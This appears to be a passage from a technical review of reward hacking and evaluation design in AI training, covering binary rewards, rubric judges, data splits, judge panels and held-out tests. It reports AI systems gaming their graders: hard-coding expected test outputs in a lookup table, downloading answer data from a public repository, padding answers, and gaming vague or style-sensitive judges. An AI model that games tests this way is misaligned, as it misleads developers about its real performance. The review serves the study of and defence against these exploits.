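| Trained with the binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The model trained with VeriScore had learned to make vague, trivially true statements and to add correct but irrelevant facts. But VeriScore differs from the binary reward in more than the number of possible values, since it checks each claim for support, while the binary reward checks the whole answer for contradictions. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two further comparisons. When the binary reward's verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead, the model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. This is the best direct evidence that coarser feedback can help. But when they turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a cut-off at 0.5, the reward remained sensitive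 to style and the model's general performance still suffered.

The binary reward could also be exploited. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers, which contained little that the documents could contradict. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested ways to limit the size of the reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, against a learned reward model whose scores have no upper limit. A judge then compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length, so a 50% win rate means no change. The model trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of comparisons. Capping the reward at a fixed value reduced the damage. The best method subtracted the score of a reference answer and passed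 the result through a sigmoid, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. The model trained this way won 70.8% of comparisons.

Another cap, which clipped each reward to within one standard deviation of the running average, gave a win rate of 0%, probably because the average rises as the model finds exploits, raising the cap too. The sigmoid's success is also weak evidence that limiting information helps, since anyone could invert the curve and recover the original score. The sigmoid instead limits the gain from pushing a high score higher. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to a more stable critic, and found a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no critic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reshaped rewards cannot withstand very aggressive optimisation and should be combined with limits on how far the model drifts.

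Other results are mixed. *Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on training an AI companion, compares two rewards for empathy. With a pass/fail reward for the outcome alone, the model learned to exploit superficial style and its results on held-out data got worse. When the developers multiplied that reward by a graded score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning, the results kept improving. The graded score also measured something new, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a finer scale. One of the project's pass/fail judges, which decided whether a reply sounded human without seeing the conversation, also led to severe reward hacking, as the model learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency. Access to the conversation mattered more than a judge's accuracy on known exploits. This judge had correctly classified about 91% of a set of deceptive replies collected from earlier training,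 while its replacement, which could see the conversation, classified only 31% correctly.

*Cooper* (2025) describes a method that keeps retraining the grader while the model learns. When the grader's output was reduced to 0 or 1, the model's average accuracy on mathematics tests was 57.9%, compared with 57.5% for a rule-based grader and 54.9% before training. The paper attributes the protection against reward hacking to the retraining, and reports that continuous rewards helped learning slightly. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (2025) reports that, in a small arithmetic experiment, a right-or-wrong reward led to higher accuracy than a continuous reward with several components. The experiment did not measure exploits.

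*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends continuous rewards when the measure is itself the goal, such as the overlap between a predicted image region and the true one. It warns that when the measure is only a proxy, a model can raise its score without getting better. This distinction fits these experiments better than a general rule in favour of one-bit feedback. A coarse scale also helps little when the verdict itself is wrong. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, training runs that used a judge with yes-or-no answers collapsed into empty submissions with half the random seeds.

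### Changes that pass/fail verdicts hide

Developers also learn less from coarse verdicts. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each pass/fail verdict from a judge model as the result of comparing an unreported score with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 6 and every score moves 50% farther from it, an 8 becomes a 9 and a 3.5 becomes a 2.25. The good answers have improved and the bad ones have got worse, but every verdict stays the same.

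Adding a third grade can reveal this change. If answers between 3 and 6 count as "partly met", the answer that fell from 3.5 to 2.25 goes from "partly met" to "not met". Cole proves that if scores follow a bell curve, two fixed cut-offs are enough to rule out every hidden stretch of this kind. With one cut-off per criterion, each criterion's scores can stretch by their own amount without changing any verdict, so how often the verdicts on different criteria agree doesn't change either.

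To test this, Cole used a judge with seven criteria on answers to two sets of mathematics and science problems, and stretched the fitted scores for one criterion at a time. None of the 14 stretches changed the pass/fail results, but all of them changed the results with three grades. When the scores were stretched by half, 1,024 answers were enough to detect the change at least 96.5% of the time, although the detector had the advantage of knowing both score distributions exactly.

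Adding more grade levels doesn't solve the whole problem. An exploit such as a confident, polished style might raise the score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion reflects overall quality. Whatever the scale, the verdicts would then look exactly as they do when the model improves. Cole constructed two models whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 points but whose grades matched across all 2,187 combinations of three grades on seven criteria.

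These were constructed examples, and Cole found no exactly hidden exploit in four searches of real candidate answers. The statistical model also failed on a third set of problems, which were about health. Cole nevertheless recommends that developers keep at least three grades where a judge can supply them, and check improvements against evidence that doesn't come from the judge.

### Qualities that the score leaves out

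Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue more generally against relying on any single score. They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result from economics that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

In their model, an AI system divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and security, while the grader measures only K of them. The true value of quality i is wᵢ, and the reward for it is rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the grader drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real goals. The system then acts as if each measured quality were worth

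λ · rᵢ + (1 − λ) · wᵢ

and each unmeasured quality only (1 − λ) · wᵢ. Given diminishing returns to effort, Wang and Huang prove that the total value is lower than it could be, and conclude that unmeasured qualities get too little effort.

For example, suppose four qualities are equally valuable, each grows as the square root of the effort spent on it, and the grader measures only one, at its true value. Total value is highest when each quality gets 25% of the effort. If λ is 0.5, the measured quality gets 57% and the others get 14% each, and total value falls by about 5%. If λ is 0.9, the measured quality gets 97% and the others get 1% each, and total value falls by 36%.

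This argument applies however many levels the score has, so making a score coarser neither causes the problem nor solves it. The problem depends on which qualities affect the score. A single pass/fail verdict can depend on many of them if an answer has to meet every criterion to pass. With ten independent criteria that a model meets 80% of the time each, about 11% of answers would pass, and each verdict would carry at most half a bit on average. An average of the ten marks gives more information, but it also lets the model neglect a difficult criterion and make up the loss on others. Chen and colleagues' binary reward failed an answer for any factual error but didn't measure usefulness, and the model's answers became less useful as it learned to make them very short.

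Wang and Huang expect the gap to widen for agents that use many tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools at least 210. They conclude that graders will cover a share of these qualities that shrinks toward zero, but they assume that each quality must be tested separately. That may be too pessimistic, because one test of the finished product can cover many interactions.

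### Coarse answers for the optimiser and fine scores for the log

The optimiser and the developers don't have to receive the same feedback. The guarantees from counting transcripts depend only on the answers that reach the optimiser. A grader can therefore return one bit to the optimiser and record the exact score, the result of each test and the judge's comments in a log that only the developers can read. In Bertran and colleagues' one-bit experiment, the software computed the full validation score for every submission but showed the agent only whether the score had improved.

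The same arrangement would answer much of Cole's objection. Cole suggests using 0, 0.5 and 1 as rewards, but developers only need to record the middle grade to detect a hidden stretch. The model could train on pass or fail while they watched all three grades. They could also log measurements outside the reward, such as answer length, which would have given early warning of the short answers in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

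The separation weakens as soon as developers act on what they read. If they use the log to choose one of 100 checkpoints, that choice can carry up to 6.6 bits about the hidden set into the final model. Accounting for this requires about 920 more hidden items at a tolerance of 5 points, which is a modest number. Rewriting the reward or restarting the run with new instructions is harder to account for, because nobody has a list of all the changes the developers might have made.

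A detailed log also reproduces the grader's flaws. The short-list program passes all 100 hidden tests, so a log of each test result shows 100 passes.

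## Separate data for search, selection and the final check

A developer who uses the grader's log to choose a checkpoint is relying on the same hidden data that the optimiser has been fitting. It is safer to divide the hidden data at random into search, selection and final splits before the run starts. The grader uses only the search split to answer the optimiser's queries. After the search, the developer uses the selection split to choose one of the saved solutions. The final split is used once to score that solution, and nobody changes the solution in response.

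Search, selection and the final check draw very different amounts of information from their data. R1-Zero's rewards could have supplied 5.3 million bits about its training tasks, whereas picking one of 40 checkpoints reveals at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits about the selection split. A data set can therefore be large enough to select a checkpoint even if it is far too small to supervise a training run.

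### The cost of choosing a winner

The description-length theorem that Bertran and colleagues apply to research agents also bounds the error in the scores used for selection. Here, the list fixed in advance is the set of candidates that exist before anyone reads the selection split. With 40 checkpoints, 2,000 items and a 5% risk of failure, every checkpoint's score is within 4.3 points of its fresh score. The bound for a single model would be 3.0 points, so having 40 to choose from adds only 1.3. The winner could still be up to 8.6 points worse than the best checkpoint, if the winner's score were 4.3 points too high and the best checkpoint's were 4.3 too low.

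The error grows faster when the developer reuses the selection split. Suppose the developer starts a second run from the first winner, selects among its 40 checkpoints on the same split, and so on for ten runs. Each choice affects which models exist later, so there are 40¹⁰ possible sequences of winners, and the error grows to about 10 points.

| Use of the selection split | Error with 2,000 items | Items needed for a 5-point error |
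|---|---|---|
| Score one model | 3.0 points | 740 |
| Choose among 40 checkpoints | 4.3 points | 1,480 |
| Ten successive choices among 40 | 10.1 points | 8,100 |
| A hundred successive choices among 40 | 30.5 points | 74,500 |

Choosing among a million checkpoints that all existed beforehand would give an error of 6.6 points, which is smaller than the error from ten successive choices among 40 checkpoints. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of times the developer uses the results to build new ones.

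The calculation for successive runs assumes that only the identity of each winning checkpoint carries over to the next run. If a developer also notices that the scores fell after step 3,000 and lowers the learning rate for the next run, they have used information that the calculation doesn't count. One remedy is to have a script read the scores and report only which checkpoint won.

The final split is necessary because the winner's selection score tends to be too high. If 40 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 80% and made their mistakes independently, the best score on 2,000 items would average about 81.9%. Checkpoints from one run share most of their mistakes, so the winner's score is usually inflated by less than this. The score on the final split doesn't have this bias if the developer accepts the first result. If the developer dislikes it, goes back to training and tests again, the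 final split is being used for selection too.

### Fresh splits and reused ones

A developer could avoid reuse by splitting the reserved data into parts and discarding each after one test. Splitting 10,000 items into ten parts of 1,000 gives ten successive models a clean test each, with a 5% risk that any of the ten results is off by more than about 5.5 percentage points. The table compares this with testing every model on all 10,000 items. The rows for the whole set use the transcript-counting guarantee, and the row for whole percentages excludes the rounding error.

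| How each look uses the 10,000 items | Error, 10 looks | Error, 100 looks |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh part each time | 5.5 points | 20.4 points |
| The whole set, answering pass or fail | 2.3 points | 6.0 points |
| The whole set, answering in whole percentages | 4.8 points | 15.2 points |
| The whole set, answering with exact scores | 6.6 points | 21.4 points |

Fresh parts beat reusing one set only when the grader returns exact scores, and then only slightly. Their main advantage is that the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping a part secret after use. The developer can then read every item in it, study the failures and even train on it without weakening the next test. A reused set loses its guarantee as soon as anyone learns more from it than the answers the calculation allows for.

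Neither method suits a search with a million queries. Keeping all million answers within 5 points would take about 3,500 items in each fresh part, or 3.5 billion in total. Fresh parts are for the few decisions developers make between runs.

### Answering from a random subsample

Blanc (2024), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, found a way to reuse a hidden set that needs no added noise. For each query, the grader draws w of its n items at random, looks only at those and returns one of a small number of possible answers. If there are T queries and r possible answers to each, the answers stay representative of the population as long as n is at least of the order of

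w · √(T · r)

Using fresh data for each query would require w · T items. In the simplest case, the grader checks one random item and returns one bit, so n items can support about n² queries instead of n. Earlier proofs about worst-case attackers imply that no method can do better than order n² in general.

The random draw provides the protection. Suppose half of 10,000 hidden items would produce a "pass". Removing any one item changes the probability of that answer by about 1 in 20,000, too little to detect from a few answers. The statistical distance that Blanc uses grows with the square of such changes, so with n hidden items, it takes on the order of n² answers before the differences add up to something an optimiser could exploit.

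Differential privacy would allow only about n of these queries, because it measures the worst-case effect of changing one item. A query might return "pass" for exactly one hidden item, and removing that item makes a "pass" impossible. Blanc's proof instead averages over which item is removed. The passing item is removed in only one of n cases, so its effect on the average is small.

Blanc also gives an upper limit on the total information the answers can reveal about the hidden sample. The limit is 4/n times the sum of w · (r − 1) over all queries. For a million one-item, one-bit queries and 28,300 hidden items, this is about 200 bits, whereas counting one bit per answer would give a limit of a million bits. A standard inequality then limits the average gap between the score on the hidden sample and the score on fresh data to 5 points.

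A million such answers yield only about 1,350 usable scores, because estimating a model's accuracy to within 5 points takes about 740 answers. Using a fresh part of the data for each of those scores would take a million items. Blanc's scoring method estimates accuracy this way, by drawing items at random and reporting the share that pass. If a submission is clearly failing after 50 items, the grader can also stop early, report the failure and save the rest of its allowance.

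In general, the theorem limits only the average error, so an unlucky run can have a larger error. For the scoring method, Blanc proves a stronger version in which reducing the risk of failure requires few extra items. The approach doesn't extend to exponentially many queries, which Thresholdout can handle if few submissions overfit. It also doesn't help when a grader runs every hidden test on every submission, because w then equals n.

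The theorem requires that the optimiser see only the grader's answer and not which item produced it. Reinforcement learning can break this condition, even though each episode queries one task and often returns one bit. R1-Zero read each question before responding, and the grader marked 16 responses to that same question. With one-bit answers, the same calculation gives about 65,000 hidden items for R1-Zero's 5.3 million rewards, and the run had roughly 200,000 questions. But if the identity of the question counts as part of the grader's answer, there are about 400,000 possible answers instead of two, and the guarantee disappears. Subsampling fits agent search better, because the grader can hide which items it used.

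### Choosing by the wrong score

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much agents lose by searching and selecting with the same data. They used 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents earn medals for reaching the scores of leading human entrants. Their agents tested each solution by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and uses each in turn to test a model trained on the other four. The agents searched for 24 hours and submitted the solution with the best validation score.

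AIDE is an existing agent that always works on its best solution so far. The medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising through the day, but its medal rate on the real test sets levelled off and fell slightly.

The researchers then gave the software access to test scores in two ways. When an agent searched as usual but the software picked its final solution by test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. When test scores also guided the search, the total gain was 9.4 to 16.6 points, depending on the search method. Picking the final solution by test score accounted for the whole gain in two methods that explore more widely, and for more than 60% of it in the greedy methods. The agents had usually found better solutions than the ones they submitted.

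These gains overstate what a better selection rule could achieve. The software chose the solution with the highest test score and reported that score, which therefore includes some luck, as does the top score among 40 equally good checkpoints. Selecting on a separate split would find some of the better solutions, but their test scores wouldn't get the same boost from luck. The same problem affects another of their results, a gain of about 10% from taking the best test score among the three solutions with the highest validation scores.

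### AIRA2's evaluation protocol

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2, a research agent built at Meta and described in March 2026, partly to close this gap. AIRA2 keeps a population of solutions. Eight workers, each with its own graphics processor, modify or combine the better ones. The system randomly divides each competition's labelled data once, and every candidate in every run uses the same division:

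- 80% is training data that the agents can see.
- 10% is the search split, which produces the scores that guide the population. The agents see the scores but not the labels.
- 10% is the selection split. Its scores reach neither the agents nor the search, and the system uses them only to pick the final solution.

The competition's own test set is the final check. The agents also no longer calculate their own scores. When a worker submits a solution, separate software runs and scores it in another container.

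In an earlier failure, an agent was competing to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Its code stored the correct outcomes as names but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect result, whatever the model predicted. A search that relies on self-reported scores would keep this solution as its best indefinitely.

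The researchers tested AIRA2 with and without the protocol on 30 competitions, with three runs of the full system on each. The table shows the percentile rank the solution would have reached on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place.

| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
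| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Results improved throughout with the protocol but peaked early and then slipped without it, although the fall between 24 and 72 hours was only half a point. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that the protocol gained 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the scores in their results table differ by 15.0 and 19.7. Either way, the gain is large compared with the standard error of about 4 points on each score.

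The experiment doesn't show which part or parts of the protocol produced the gain, because the version without it differed in several ways. That version let agents report their own scores, choose their own validation data and change that data from one solution to the next. It also had no hidden labels and no separate selection split.

In one comparison that isolates the selection split, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the rest of the protocol but picked the final solution by its score on the search split, which had guided the whole run. The results differed only marginally from those with the unseen split. Test performance also kept rising under both selection rules, which is the stronger evidence, because a fresh selection split could not have made up for a search whose candidates had all overfitted. With the protocol in place, choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more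 percentile points.

The researchers conclude that the decline reported in earlier work came from noisy evaluation rather than memorised data. "Noise" here includes both sample overfitting, where a solution wins because its agent drew an easy validation split, and a grader flaw, the scoring bug. Fixed splits address the overfitting, and external scoring removes the agents' scoring bugs.

The medal counts are consistent with bugs and other false successes causing much of the damage. After 24 hours, AIRA2 won gold medals in 32.2% of runs with the protocol and 30.7% without it, although the average ranks differed by 15 points. Perhaps most runs went about equally well either way and a minority went badly wrong. The medal rates have standard errors of about 5 points, so this is only a possibility.

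The absence of overfitting to the search split is less surprising given how few queries were made. If each worker completes 1 to 20 heavy experiments a day, eight workers complete 24 to 480 in three days. Bertran and colleagues' agents ran for up to several hundred iterations with exact scores, and their validation and holdout results also stayed close on all eight data sets. Both experiments made far fewer queries than a reinforcement-learning run does, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting may appear as agents get more computing power.

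### Overtuning

Selection can also go wrong in ordinary model tuning. Hyperparameters are settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Tuning software tries many combinations and keeps the one with the best validation score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call it overtuning when this process replaces a good choice with a worse one.

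Their definition covers every configuration that held the best validation score at some point. Overtuning is the test error of the last such configuration minus the lowest test error among them. If the first has a test error of 20%, a later one reaches 15%, and the last has 16% despite its better validation score, overtuning is 1 point. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement in test error over the first configuration, here 5 points, which gives 0.2. A value of 1 means that all of the improvement was lost, and a higher value means that the last configuration is worse than the first.

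Overtuning is different from score inflation. If every configuration's validation score is 3 points too high, the scores are misleading, but the ranking is right and there is no overtuning. Selection requires only a good ranking, while a final check also requires accurate scores.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies, leaving out runs in which tuning had barely improved the test result. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and in 70% relative overtuning was below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, so the developer would have done better to keep the first configuration. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs.

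The runs behind these figures used random search or a fixed grid, so earlier scores did not influence which configurations came next. The losses came from choosing the luckiest candidate on limited data. In a separate comparison, two optimisers that learn from earlier scores overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts.

In a statistical model of 14,400 runs, the odds of overtuning were about 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500, and about 38% lower with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation split. More data and the steadier scores from repeated cross-validation improve the search itself, while a selection split only improves the final choice.

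A selection split also takes data away from the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, who tuned one type of classifier on 118 data sets and found that reserving a separate selection set made the final models worse. With 1,000 labelled examples, a 10% selection split has 100 items, and the guaranteed bound on the error when choosing among 40 candidates is about 19 points. The noise in such a small split can easily outweigh the bias that it removes. AIRA2 reserved 20% of its labels and never retrained the winner on them, a loss of training data that matters less when the data set is large.

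The tuning records also complicate AIRA2's case for fixed splits. One of the seven studies included runs that drew a new validation split for each configuration. Averaged over all settings, redrawing the split made overtuning slightly more common. But it reduced overtuning and led to better final choices when each configuration was scored on a single validation split, using a metric for how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. Because redrawing is not always harmful, the agents' own scoring code is a more likely source of AIRA2's trouble.

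Sets of agent tasks are often much smaller than these data sets. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested methods that automatically rewrite an agent's instructions and code. One of them, GEPA, raised the agent's pass rate from 62.5% to 70.8% on the tasks used for tuning. When the researchers added new tasks, the tuned agent scored 54.5% on the combined set and the original agent 56.8%. These percentages are consistent with as few as 44 attempts, in which case the tuned agent passed only one fewer than the original. The tuned instructions are better evidence of overfitting, since they had grown from 5 lines to 103 and contained details of individual tasks. The researchers work for RELAI, whose own optimiser came first in the comparison.

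### The same flaw in every split

Splitting data at random helps catch errors that are specific to one split, but not systematic flaws. If the search split happens to contain a few wrong labels, a model that has learned them gains nothing on the selection split, where different items are wrong. When one generator produces all the data, or one judge gives all the verdicts, every split has the same weakness.

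Suppose the test generator for the two-numbers task produces 10,000 lists of at most 50 numbers, and the developer divides them into three splits. The short-list program, which fails on lists longer than 1,000 numbers, scores 100% on every split. A slower program that attempts lists of every length might time out occasionally and score 98% regardless of length. The developer follows the procedure correctly and selects the short-list program, which then gets only about 80% on users' lists, making it the worse choice. The statistical guarantee from the final split applies only to lists like those the generator produces.

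The same would happen with the grader that led Arunkumar and colleagues' model to pad its explanations. Using that grader to choose among checkpoints, even on reserved cases, would favour those that padded most effectively.

The bug in the chatbot competition is another example. AIRA2 avoided it because a different, external grader determined the scores instead of the agents' own code. If the external grader had contained the same mistake, every submission would have received a perfect score on the search, selection and test data.

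Splitting the data also fails when the answers to all the parts are available elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. They then read the code of its solutions and found no integrity problems in six of the 11, but raised concerns about the other five. On a set of questions about financial reports, the evaluation system hid the test labels, but an agent downloaded the original data from a public repository and built a table of the correct answers. It scored 1.0, where the best published result was 0.78. Such a table would work equally well on any random part of the data, and the researchers discovered it only by reading the code.

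## Separate graders for training and for checking

A second grader can expose a flaw that every data split shares, provided it doesn't have the same flaw. A grader that tests programs on lists of 2,000 numbers would soon catch the short-list program. But if another team wrote a grader from scratch and also stopped at 50 numbers, the program would pass again. The value of a second grader depends on how often both graders are wrong about the same program.

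### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

Developers who use judge models often combine several from different companies, hoping that their errors will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families. Each judge classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

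For each judge, Kohli writes down a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, then calculates the correlation φ between the lists of two judges. It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If the average correlation over all pairs is φ̄, then k judges are worth

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ̄)

independent votes. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent estimates divides their variance by k, whereas averaging k correlated ones divides it only by n_eff.

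Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation (φ̄) of 0.391. The denominator is therefore 1 + 8 × 0.391, or about 4.13, and the nine judges are equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.18, independent votes. If the average correlation stays the same, adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/φ̄, or about 2.56.

| Average correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | no limit |
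| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On another set of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

Mixing model families barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

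Some of this correlation exists because certain items are hard or debatable for everyone. But on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. All of Kohli's tasks involved classifying items or choosing between two answers, so judges that review code or long essays may behave differently.

For a checking grader, a related number matters more: the chance that it errs on an item the training grader has already got wrong. If both have error rate e and their errors have correlation φ, that chance is

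e + φ · (1 − e)

Kohli's judges erred on about 32% of items, so the formula gives 59%. For judges that err on 5% of items, the same correlation gives 42%. These figures describe ordinary items, before any optimiser has searched for judging errors. An exploit repeats one error on many tasks, so a checking judge may catch nearly every instance of one exploit and miss every instance of another.

### One judge for training and three for checking

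*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, followed such errors through whole training runs. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a single judge model decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the Qwen model's answers against the same rubrics, but its marks never affected training.

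In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria that most of the panel rejected. For the strong judge, both figures were about 5%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had gained credit since the previous check. They measured the share of that credit, weighted by points, that all three panel judges rejected.

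| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. The share of wrong credit can rise because the model finds more exploits or because it runs out of real improvements, and both make further training less worthwhile. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. In medical runs with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, wrong credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The researchers ran each setup only once, so they can't say how much the results vary by chance.

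They then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training.

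If two quite different judges fail in the same ways, the panel's three judges may share some of those failures, and the researchers accept that they can't rule this out. The table counts an error only when all three reject the criterion, so it would miss any error that even one of them shared, and the true rates are probably higher than the reported ones.

### A flaw in the rubric

A better judge can't correct a rubric with the wrong criteria. The researchers had the panel of three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without them.

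On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers became more complete by 1.07 points, but less factually correct by 0.85, less relevant by 1.10 and less concise by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for making true claims or leaving out something undesirable. The model could therefore earn points by adding material. The researchers didn't test this explanation by rewriting the rubrics, so it rests on a correlation.

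The same judge models gave opposite verdicts because they had different instructions. A checking grader needs to differ from the training grader in the part that is flawed. Using a different model with the same rubric exposed the weak judge's errors. Flaws in the rubric showed up when the same models graded without it. A developer who had only replaced the model would have concluded that the run with the strong judge had gone well.

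### A stopping signal without a panel

Marking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. The researchers also propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model in training and the rubrics. For each of 300 questions, they show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

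gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

If an answer's average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

In each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 training steps of the score's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or just before the end of every run, so under a weak judge it did not indicate that training should stop earlier.

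This measure misses what the rubric misses. It kept improving to the end under the strong judge, although the judges without rubrics preferred the original model. It would also make a poor reward. A model that learned to ignore any rubric it was shown would assign its answers the same probability with or without the rubric, which would bring the gap to zero without improving the model. The researchers checked that this hadn't happened in their runs, where the gap was only a measurement.

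### Held-out tests for code

Two studies of coding agents reach different conclusions about held-out tests because their tests measure different things.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. For a database, one test might select rows, another join two tables and a third group results. The held-out tests combined these features in one query, as the specification required. The visible tests weren't a hidden grader, because the agents could read them, but they relate to the held-out tests as a hidden training grader relates to a separate grader used for checking.

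Nearly all agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One database scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones. Each of its features worked alone, but its parts didn't share information about tables and columns.

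An agent writing a C compiler computed the expected outputs of the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had produced a real compiler that scored 53% and 43% on the same two sets. The search software kept the table because its visible score was higher.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but these programs failed in different ways. The compiler is a lookup program and would have failed new single-feature tests. The database would probably have passed them, because the flaw in the original tests was that none combined features. In the earlier formula, the compiler's 97 points belong in the first bracket and most of the database's 65 in the second. A third set of tests, made up of new single-feature tests, would separate the two brackets.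 Some of the gap also reflects ordinary inability, since combining features is harder, and deliberate exploits were rare.

The second study, *EvilGenie*, used 154 competitive programming problems and held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. These tests came from the same source as the visible ones, so they could detect memorised answers but not a weakness in the whole test suite. Across three coding agents, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Ten of them had hard-coded answers or relied on shortcuts, while the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more programs used shortcuts that passed both the visible and held-out tests.

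A judge model that read the problem and the program did better than the held-out tests. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and the held-out tests added little to its verdicts. Unlike the tests, which checked only a program's output, the judge could examine how the program worked. The evidence is thin, though, because the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases and the researchers reviewed few of the programs that no method had flagged. They also note that judges have done worse on larger software projects than on short contest problems.

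New kinds of tests can also help an agent fix a flaw if the developer lets the agent see them. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents combination tests, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and it hardly changed on several other tasks, probably because the agents couldn't do the work even when they knew what the tests required.

### Checking the best of 150 attempts

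A check needs to be more robust in agent search because the winner is chosen from many candidates. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that used separate graders for search, selection and the final check. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each behaviour, five agents shared their results and submitted about 150 trained models for scoring.

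The search score came from three to five benchmarks whose test examples the agents never saw. The researchers then chose whichever of the leading methods did best on another benchmark, which they hadn't told the agents about. They did the final check with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one model invents scenarios and talks with the trained model over several turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The researchers also applied the winning methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

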